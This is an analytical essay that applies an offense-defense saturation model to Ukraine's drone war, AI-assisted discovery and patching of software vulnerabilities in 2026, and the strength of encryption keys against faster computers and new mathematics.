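Ukraine's General Staff estimates that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month, as Smart and Pfarrer (2026) report in *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*. By ISW's count of territory, that is more than 3,400 casualties per square kilometer of net gain. Saillofest finds that from January 2025 to November 2026, Russia tended to gain less ground in the months when it lost more men. The casualty figures come from one side of the war and leave out Ukraine's own losses.

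Drones appear to cause most of the Russian casualties. Ukraine's Defense Ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones from January to late October, according to Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. The General Staff's running total of Russian losses rose from about 1.21 million at the start of the year to 1.58 million by 27 October; the later figure is from h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026). These numbers put the drones' share at about four-fifths. The share may have fallen in the autumn, since the ministry's drone count averaged about 1,100 a day in October, while the General Staff reported 2,250 losses of all kinds on one day. Ukraine's former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov gave a higher figure of 95%, but it refers to strikes, not casualties, according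 to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.

Casualties have not risen in proportion to the number of drones. Ukraine's defense procurement agency contracted for 300% more drones in 2026 than in 2025, according to h.ua, yet monthly casualties stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000 from January to September. Some of those drones may not have arrived yet. Soldiers also adapt by moving in small groups and staying hidden, which saves lives but makes a large breakthrough harder.

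Other causes could also explain the deadlock. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through a thinly held Russian line in the Kharkiv region. Russia then called up several hundred thousand men, and both sides laid minefields and dug in. The front had largely hardened by late 2023, before drones dominated it. Saturation fits this history well, but soldiers and mines produced much of that saturation. Drones have since made it harder to undo, and they also protect the territory Russia already holds, as trenches and machine guns protected the German army in France.

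The infiltration is a problem for the model's measure of success because getting through the line achieves much less when the defender can keep striking behind it. Small groups of Russian soldiers do get past Ukrainian positions, but Ukrainian drone operators then hunt them and the people who bring them supplies.

### Strikes on cities

An attacker using long-range drones can hit a power station without holding any ground, while the defender has to protect many cities at once.

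For years, Russia's main long-range drone was the Geran-2, a version of the Iranian Shahed with a piston engine and a speed of 150–180 kilometers an hour. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes how Ukraine learned to stop it. Microphones located the drones by their engine noise, and radar and cameras helped track them. Operators then launched small electric interceptor drones, which steered themselves toward the target at the end of the flight.

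By spring 2026 Ukraine was doing this on a large scale. In *A war of drones*, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) find that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, and Ukraine shot them down at a high rate. Russian launches then declined noticeably. For a while, defensive drones seemed to be approaching the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe had thought possible.

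Russia responded with a faster drone, the Geran-3, its first jet-powered model. It flies at 300–350 kilometers an hour but has a shorter range and a smaller warhead than the Geran-2. Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine intercepted a smaller share of all drones. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate this.

Ukraine has since reversed much of the decline in its interception rate. It shot down 55% of jet drones in September (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*) and nearly 60% in October (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*). In the last full week of November, it shot down 77% of jet drones and 91% of slower drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

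Cities may still be no safer, because Russia is launching many more jet drones. Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 of them that November week, which implies that Russia launched about 1,100, up from about 340 a week in July. Unless Ukraine stopped fewer than a quarter of the July drones, more got past its defenses that week than in a typical week of July, though not all of them hit their targets. The missile formula also implies that the number getting through can rise even while the interception rate holds steady or improves.

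The cost of defense varies widely with the weapon. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the cost of stopping one jet drone at between $2,000, with an interceptor drone, and $4 million. Ukraine shot down about 850 in that November week, which would have cost $1.7 million at the lowest price and $3.4 billion at the highest. Ukraine uses a mixture of interceptor drones, fighter aircraft and other weapons, so the true cost lies in between.

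The defense's ability to keep up therefore depends heavily on the cheap interceptors. *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that models fast enough to catch jet drones had done well in tests by September, but that mass production was the bottleneck. Russia has a cost problem as well, since its jet drones cost several times as much as the old ones, according to Meduza. But it seems willing to pay. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, cites Russian documents that show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russia was intensifying its attacks on Kyiv and other cities in early December.

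Russia also has a large area to defend, which helps Ukraine attack its oil refineries. Hill (2026), in the newsletter *Ukraine Update*, reports that the strikes have cut Russia's fuel output and that Russia now imports 400,000 barrels of fuel a day. Drones have made it hard for either army to advance on the ground, but they have let both countries damage targets far behind the front.

This part of the war also shows a limit of the model, which assumes the weapons stay the same while their numbers grow. An attacker who faces saturation has a strong reason to change weapons, and the defender may then have to start again with new interceptors.

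### Whether drones have revolutionized war

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) reject three common beliefs: that drones favor offense because air defenses struggle to detect them, that they let weak armies match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They describe air warfare as a competition between hiders and finders, in which aircraft try to avoid detection, air defenses try to find them, and each side keeps adapting to the other's improvements.

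Calcara and colleagues tested these beliefs against the wars in Libya (2019–20), Syria (2011–21) and Nagorno-Karabakh (2020), where many observers had credited Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia to drones. They concluded that drones were vulnerable to air defenses and electronic jamming, and depended on skilled people and expensive supporting equipment.

But they studied only large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms and fly for many hours at medium altitude. The war in Ukraine has largely supported their conclusions about these drones. Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion, but became much less useful near the front once Russia had organized its air defenses.

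The small drones at the front and the one-way drones aimed at cities are a harder test. Calcara and colleagues were right that drones would not generally favor offense on the ground, but this is partly for a reason they did not give, which is that drones have become one of the main defensive weapons. Drone attacks on cities also follow the pattern of move and countermove they described. But the Geran-2 got through more because it was cheap enough to launch in thousands than because it was hard to detect. An argument about whether radar can find a drone does not settle whether a defender can afford to shoot them all down.

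Their doubt that drones could help a weaker army has held up less well. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and most of the losses it inflicts now seem to come from weapons that cost a tiny fraction as much as a tank or an aircraft. It still relies on trained operators, shared battlefield data and foreign money, so drones have narrowed the gap between the two armies without closing it. Close combat also continues, because Russia still takes ground by sending infantry forward on foot and Ukrainian soldiers still have to clear them out.

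## Software flaws found by attackers and defenders with AI

Any large program contains mistakes, and some let an outsider steal data or take over a computer. Criminals and spies look for ways to exploit the same flaws that developers are trying to find and fix. A flaw is called a zero-day if an attacker knows about it and the people who could fix it don't. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear site, for example, used four zero-days in Windows.

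Attackers and defenders now both use AI to search for software flaws. They are looking for the same ones, so a defender who finds and repairs a flaw takes it away from every attacker. Faster searching could therefore leave attackers with very few flaws to exploit, but it could also reveal flaws much faster than anyone can repair them.

### Counting zero-days

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model to show that software should follow the same pattern as their model of a front line, OD-scaling. Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's software. Let A and D be the attacker's and the defender's effort, in units that each find one flaw on average. Then:

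zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker finds A flaws, or all N if there are no more to find. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
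| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At first, more searching helps the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Later the defender has found so many that most of the attacker's discoveries are useless. Some algebra gives the turning point. Doubling both efforts produces more zero-days if the defender was finding less than a third of the flaws, and fewer if it was finding more than a third. (This holds as long as the attacker was finding no more than half of them.)

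The last column is less encouraging for defenders. It is calculated by assuming that each side finds exactly as many flaws as its effort implies, chosen at random. An attacker who needs only one zero-day is almost as well off when the defender has found 8 of the 10 flaws as when it has found 2. Against such an attacker, saturation has to be nearly complete before it helps the defender much.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions. The least important is that each extra unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last, until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the pattern still holds if returns diminish instead.

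The model assumes that what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose 5 of the 10 flaws are easy and 5 are hard, and each side finds 4 of the easy ones and 1 of the hard ones. The attacker then expects 4 × 1/5 + 1 × 4/5 = 1.6 zero-days, compared with 2.5 if each side had found 5 flaws at random. If both sides always found the same flaws, there would be no zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that automated tools might produce more of this overlap than human searchers do, which would favor the defender.

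The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose programmers add 10 a month, and defenders find and fix a fifth of all the flaws present each month. The number of flaws settles at 50, since a fifth of 50 is 10. If AI doubles the defenders' rate to two-fifths, the number falls to 25. But if AI also lets programmers write twice as much code and so add 20 flaws a month, the number returns to 50. Defenders reach saturation only if they find most flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

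### The older dispute about looking for flaws

Before AI tools were good at finding software flaws, researchers disagreed about whether defenders should look for them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined reports of flaws in several operating systems and found no clear evidence that the flaws were running out. If a program has many flaws, a defender will seldom find one that an attacker was about to find, so fixing it prevents few attacks. But announcing the fix reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against anyone who has not installed the fix. This fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where defenders have found only a small share of the flaws.

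In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found signs that the supply of software flaws could run down. They traced flaws in the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and separated those in the oldest version they studied from those that came with later code. Reports of the old flaws became less frequent, but the decline was slow. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took more than two and a half years to find. OpenBSD's developers also care unusually strongly about security, so other software may have improved less.

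Much of the dispute concerned the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that a second party finds independently within a given time. A government with a secret stock of zero-days has a better case for keeping them if nobody else is likely to find them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-days from a private stock and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, put the rate at 15–20%, based on over 4,300 flaws, many in web browsers and Android phones.

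At RAND's rate, about 94 of 100 zero-days would still be secret after a year, compared with 80 to 85 at the higher rate. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. A private stock holds flaws that have already gone unnoticed for a while, whereas many people search the same parts of popular browsers and report what they find. Both estimates date from when people did most of the searching.

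### What AI found in 2026

In early 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, scanned its code with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Firefox 148 fixed 22 security flaws found in the scan. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found in that trial.

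The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all." Mozilla also had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. In the model, if better AI kept uncovering kinds of flaws that nobody had known to look for, N would in effect grow along with the search, and defenders would get no closer to finding them all.

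Every program has a finite number of flaws, so Holley's claim is really that the number is small enough to exhaust. The 271 fixes do not settle this, because they came from an initial evaluation and later scans could find many more. (Nor were they necessarily zero-days in the sense used here, since nobody knows how many of them attackers had already found.)

One way to estimate the total number of flaws is to compare two searches, as ecologists do when they catch, mark and release animals to estimate a population. If one search finds 50 flaws and another finds 40, including 20 of the same ones, the second search found 40% of the first group. If it also found 40% of all flaws, there are about 100 in total. The estimate is too low when both searches tend to find the same easy flaws.

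*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives data on how far AI searches overlap. The researchers tested ten small, inexpensive models on 95 known flaws in eight open-source projects. AISLE, the security company they worked for, had originally found these flaws with its own AI system. Each model searched the relevant files four times. It got credit only if its finding matched the published flaw's piece of code, cause, attack conditions and effect.

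The best model found 65 of the flaws in four searches. Four searches split evenly among the four leading models found 68 on average, and all ten models together found 84. Simecek and colleagues emphasize that different models find different flaws, and that a mixture of cheap models can beat a more expensive one. Twelve searches split among three models found 70 flaws for $66, while the best model's four searches cost $128.

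The models' results also overlap a great deal. If the ten models had succeeded or failed independently, then given their individual scores, fewer than one flaw would be expected to be found by all of them, and fewer than one missed by all. In fact, 21 flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. Nine of those 11 were in projects written in C, an older programming language used in much of the internet's basic software.

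Attackers and defenders with cheap AI will probably find many of the same easy flaws, which helps defenders who act quickly. The side with the better model may have an advantage in finding the hardest flaws. Luck also matters, since a single search found on average only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four searches. A defender who scans only once leaves flaws that an attacker could find by running the same model again.

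These scores overstate what small models can do alone, because the researchers told them which files to examine. An AI system had already found all 95 flaws, so the test also leaves out any that AI tends to miss. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gives the models less help. The strongest of seven models found 116 distinct bugs in central parts of Windows, while three models that anyone can download found 13 to 19 each. One of the three, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the lowest cost per bug, at $11. An attacker with a free model is therefore well behind a defender with the best one, but can still afford to search.

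AI had not found every flaw. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), published in August, included 13 challenges with confirmed flaws that none of its three models triggered.

### Why repair became the bottleneck

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. Through its Project Glasswing program, it gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

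Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic's own staff had carefully checked 1,752 of these by May, and 1,587 were real. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. (The flaw was in the software, not in the mathematics of encryption.)

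Maintainers had patched 75 of the about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The number was low partly because many of the reports were recent, and developers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But the maintainers of open-source projects are often volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

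About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and their use in attacks. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings by then, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
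| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, more than twice as many. Garrity could not reconcile the two figures and suspected that AI had written part of the ledger with too little human review. Even by the higher figure, maintainers had fixed fewer than a fifth of the flaws reported to them. Garrity prefers to compare the lower figure with all 26,153 findings, which gives 0.8%, but most of those findings were still unchecked, and some will turn out not to be flaws.

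Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its checked findings were real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems because withdrawn findings make up only about a tenth of the ledger, though that share could rise as maintainers work through the rest. The evidence on severity is stronger. Among flaws rated by both the model and maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and maintainers only 51.3%.

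Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had evidently found these, or had removed them by accident while changing the code. If AI is raising the rediscovery rate, as *HoF-Bench* suggests it might be, waiting a long time to report a flaw is more dangerous than it used to be.

### When the backlog grows

Whether repairs keep up depends on a simple condition. The backlog grows whenever valid findings arrive faster than people can fix them:

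backlog = starting backlog + (findings per week − fixes per week) × weeks

A project that receives 20 valid findings a week and can fix 10 will have 260 unfixed after half a year. If AI doubles both rates, the backlog will grow twice as fast and reach 520 in the same time.

Long delays can also develop before a project reaches that limit, because findings arrive unevenly and some take much longer to fix than others. In a standard queueing model with one repairer, the average time from report to fix is 1 / (capacity − arrivals). If the repairer can fix 10 flaws a week, the average time is a fifth of a week when 5 arrive each week, one week when 9 arrive, and ten weeks when 9.9 arrive.

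False reports use up the same capacity. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a week, and it takes one hour to check a report and four more to fix a real flaw. If every report is real, the maintainer can fix 8 flaws a week. If three out of four are false, each real flaw takes four hours of checking and four of fixing, so the maintainer can fix only 5. AI can reduce this work as well as add to it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of Anthropic's partners in Glasswing, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, with fewer false alarms than its staff would expect from human testers.

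The zero-day model leaves all this out because it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but the flaw stays usable until someone writes a fix and users install it. In the 10-flaw example, if each side finds 8 flaws instead of 2 and the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws, the same as before. If the defender can fix only 3, the attacker has 8 × 7/10 = 5.6. Better searching on both sides then helps the attacker a great deal, even though the defender knows about most of the flaws.

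If the flaws are finite, the backlog is temporary. Mozilla moved its staff onto the work and got through its 271 flaws. Across the world's software, disclosures showed no sign of peaking by autumn. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. CISA, a US government agency, counted more than 67,000 by late September, when experts were projecting 96,000 for the year.

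More disclosures are partly good news, since people can now fix the flaws disclosed. But each disclosure also makes work for everyone who runs the affected software. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned of a "patch wave," in which new flaws emerge faster than most organizations can fix them.

### What the head start was worth

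Glasswing was an attempt to give the most important defenders a few months to find flaws in their software while attackers were still using weaker tools. Anthropic argued that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent criminals from misusing one.

The lead probably helped companies that control their own code a lot. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times the usual number of patches. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Even customers using an Anthropic security tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that companies can repair their own code directly, whereas fixes to open-source software usually have to go through volunteers.

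The head start helped much less where repairs were slow, because a flaw that waits five months for a fix uses up five months of it. Organizations outside the program also had to wait for others to fix the software they relied on, and then install the fixes themselves.

It is less clear how much of an advantage the restriction preserved. AISLE's researchers had earlier found that small downloadable models could reproduce much of the analysis behind some of the best-known discoveries by the strongest models, once someone had picked out the relevant code. This suggests attackers did not need Mythos Preview for that analysis, but picking out the code is a large part of the work. The gap between strong and weak models was much wider in the Windows tests, where models had to search more freely. Most likely, the restriction mainly delayed the harder discoveries.

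### Which side can automate more

In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot use AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, in the same way as attackers (*One does not simply defend agentically*, NCSC, 2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons.

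An attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, so an AI agent can see that an attack failed and try again without asking anyone. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal. If a company changes its settings and nothing bad happens, it can't tell from that whether the change stopped an attack or no one attacked.

Mistakes also usually hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender works on systems that people are using, so a bad patch or a badly chosen rule can cut staff off from the network or stop a business from running. Hurried patches have already been blamed for outages. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each risky action and take responsibility for it, which makes human judgment a bottleneck for defenders only.

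Mozilla takes nearly the opposite view, that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees that the technology favors defenders, provided they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of defensive work. Finding a flaw in source code has a clear test of success, since a developer can often reproduce the fault and then check that it is gone. Mozilla can also test a fix on its own machines before millions of browsers update automatically. Chismon's argument applies best to an organization with many connected systems, some of them old, where nobody can be sure what a change will break. A hospital, for example, can't restart its network every time a patch comes out.

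Defenders have advantages besides patching. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine asymmetries that favor them. They design the network attackers must get through, they can watch what happens on it, and they can build it to survive a partial break-in. Attackers choose whom to strike and when, and may need to succeed only once. AI could strengthen either set of advantages. An agent that reads every log would make better use of the defender's view of the network, and this job is fairly safe to automate because reading a log can't take a system down.

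Chismon recommends starting with low-risk work of this kind, such as summarizing threat intelligence. For anything riskier, the NCSC advises organizations to consider how far an action reaches, how much it could affect, how critical the systems are, how predictable the result is, and whether the action can be reversed. The agency is building its own AI defense system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, so it evidently expects that the imbalance can be reduced. But Chismon says making autonomous defense safe enough is still an unsolved problem.

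His strongest claim, that attackers will gain more overall, depends on how much defensive work falls into the risky category. Many organizations cannot currently buy software that updates itself safely. If most could, his argument would be much weaker.

### Attacks in 2026

The attack figures changed markedly over the year. In late September Martin noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. A few days later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared the use of flaws in 2026 with the year before. Attackers used 141 distinct flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing*, gives Google's monthly averages, from which one can work out the last row of this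 table:

| Flaws used in attacks, monthly average | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already known to the developer | 2.5 | 7 |

Zero-days rose by more than a third, but the use of known flaws nearly tripled. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to learn from patches and public announcements than to discover new flaws. In one case, a security company's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of the public announcement and five more groups within seven. Rescorla described this danger in 2005, but both the discovery and the response are now much faster.

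The figures have other possible explanations. Disclosures doubled over the same eight months, so attackers had more published flaws to choose from, and investigators may have become better at noticing attacks. The 141 flaws were still a tiny fraction of those disclosed, and one might expect many more if AI discovery simply helped attackers.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combined ready-made hacking software, originally meant for testing an organization's own defenses, with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to better ones. The software lets attackers work faster, search more thoroughly and spend less, but it also generates a lot of activity, which helps defenders notice it.

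Google counted the distinct flaws that attackers used, while the NCSC described how many attacks organizations were facing. An attacker who uses one old flaw against thousands of victims adds only one to Google's count. Google's data also stop in August, before the rise that the NCSC saw. The quiet summer is therefore consistent with the busy autumn, and the September reports are a poor guide to the situation in December.

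According to NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the attacks relied on familiar problems, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. A password that someone forgot to remove might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can now find it in minutes. The zero-day model doesn't cover such weaknesses. Even if Mozilla fixed every flaw in Firefox, a company with an exposed password would be no safer from this kind of attack.

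### Strong and weak defenders

So far, whether AI helps or hurts on balance depends on the defender. Mozilla and Cloudflare have the staff to check findings and to write, test and quickly release fixes. For them, AI may well be bringing saturation closer. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library gets just as many findings without the staff to handle them. An organization that only uses the software can't fix it, so it has to wait for a patch and then find time to install it.

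Such an organization can end up worse off even if AI speeds up attackers and developers equally, because installing patches can remain slow. AI may help attackers study a patch and developers write one, but the organization may still need as long as before to check that the patch doesn't break anything. The BeyondTrust flaw shows that attackers can already start in under a week.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames part of Britain's exposure on years of buying "tech on the cheap," and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Old systems are often the hardest to patch, because their makers no longer support them or nobody dares to switch them off. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) extended the warning to all organizations.

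Organizations that cannot patch quickly can still reduce the harm. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication, and thorough network logs, none of which depends on a particular patch arriving in time. These measures can stop an attacker who has got in from getting much further, or at least help the defender notice. They do not require AI, and most security agencies recommended them long before AI could find flaws.

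## Encryption when computers and mathematics improve for both sides

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Even if the software has no flaws, an attacker can try every key until one works. Faster computers speed up this search, but they also help defenders encrypt, and defenders have gained more so far. The effect of better mathematics is less predictable, because it can eliminate the defenders' advantage.

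### Longer keys against faster computers

A secret key of k bits has 2^k possible values, so each extra bit doubles an attacker's work in trying them all but adds very little to the work of encrypting. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key adds about 40% to the work of encrypting with AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher, but multiplies the attacker's work by 2^128, a 39-digit number.

If everyone's computers become 1,024 times faster, a defender can make an attack take as long as it did before by adding 10 bits to the key, since 1,024 is 2^10. Even with the longer key, the defender encrypts nearly 1,024 times faster than before. The ratio formula for a contest, in which a common factor cancels, fits this case badly because a small, fixed effort by the defender offsets each doubling of the attacker's speed.

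None of this helps a defender who keeps the old key length. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 with a 56-bit key, which has about 72 quadrillion possible values. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. The government still reaffirmed the standard as late as 1993.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to win a public contest to break DES. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of them. Six months later the same machine, helped by volunteers' computers, found a key in less than a day. Even a machine a billion times faster would need over 100 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

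Many organizations had built DES into their equipment, so the quick fix was to run it three times with different keys. This tripled the computation needed to encrypt and multiplied the computation needed for the best practical attack by about 2^56. The US standards agency, NIST, approved AES in 2001 but did not withdraw DES until 2005.

### Why RSA needs much longer keys

AES and DES work only if both people already share a secret key. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate securely because anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. In RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who can factor the product into those two primes can work out the private key.

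Factoring methods are far faster than trying every possibility, so RSA keys have to be much longer than secret keys of the same strength. NIST rates a 2,048-bit RSA key as about as strong as a 112-bit secret key, and a 3,072-bit one as about as strong as a 128-bit secret key. The extra 1,024 bits therefore double the attacker's work only 16 times. The owner's work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so it increases to about 3.4 times as much. By the same arithmetic, the owner could offset computers that are 1,024 times faster with about 640 extra bits and a little more than twice as many steps, which still strongly favors the defender.

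Attackers keep advancing. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September. Claude helped coordinate the computers but did not discover a new method, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Longer keys can offset this kind of progress, and Ivezic still considers 2,048-bit keys out of reach of ordinary computers.

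### How mathematics can remove the gap

A better attack may only reduce the work of breaking each key by a fixed factor. Defenders can then add bits to their keys, just as they do when computers get faster. But a better attack can also change how fast the work grows with key length, and then extra bits may hardly help.

In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor found a fast way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer, a machine that uses the physics of very small systems to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. His method relies on a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. (In general, one has to find the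 factors that these neighbors share with the original number, and some choices of starting number in place of 7 fail.) An ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of the cycle for a 600-digit number, but a large quantum computer could do it quickly.

The table shows roughly what happens when a defender doubles the length of a key.

| Key and attack | Defender's work | Attacker's work |
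|---|---|---|
| 128-bit AES key, trying every key | × 1.4 | × 2^128 |
| 2,048-bit RSA key, ordinary computer | × 8 | × 1 trillion |
| 2,048-bit RSA key, Shor's method | × 8 | × 8 |

In the last row, both sides' work grows at the same rate, so a longer key no longer gives the defender a growing lead. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key family, has the same weakness. AES is much less vulnerable because Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for searching keys, halves the key's effective length, and using a 256-bit key makes up for that.

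*Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), a framework for AI agents that design quantum algorithms, has produced a detailed program for factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number. The paper proves that the program succeeds with a probability of at least 99%, given a condition that randomly chosen primes almost always meet. Attackers cannot yet run it because quantum computers are still too small and make too many errors, but Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports results from Google and the start-up Oratomic that could bring the threat closer than many scientists expected.

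Some attacks on encryption do not need a quantum computer. SIKE was a candidate for the new generation of encryption meant to resist quantum attacks, and the ideas behind it had withstood more than a decade of study. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from the 1990s to recover a SIKE key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor.

### What nobody has proved

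Encryption with short keys depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, so people trust a cipher mainly because experts have tried and failed to break it.

The open question of P versus NP bears on this, but not every answer would settle it. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Checking a guessed key is quick, so if P equals NP, finding the key is quick too, and one-way functions do not exist. But "quickly" here means only that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If that power were 100, the method would be too slow to use in practice.

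Most experts expect that P does not equal NP. A proof of that would show that some problems are hard in their worst cases, but encryption needs problems that are hard almost every time someone picks a key at random. Factoring could also turn out to be easy even if P does not equal NP, since nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP.

In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described several worlds that mathematicians cannot rule out as our own. In one, which he called Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible. People could still encrypt with shared secret keys and sign documents digitally, but two strangers could not agree on a secret over a public line.

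### What AI found in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One halves the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a file or message. Doubling the key would restore HAWK's strength but remove much of its appeal. The other applies to versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard uses.

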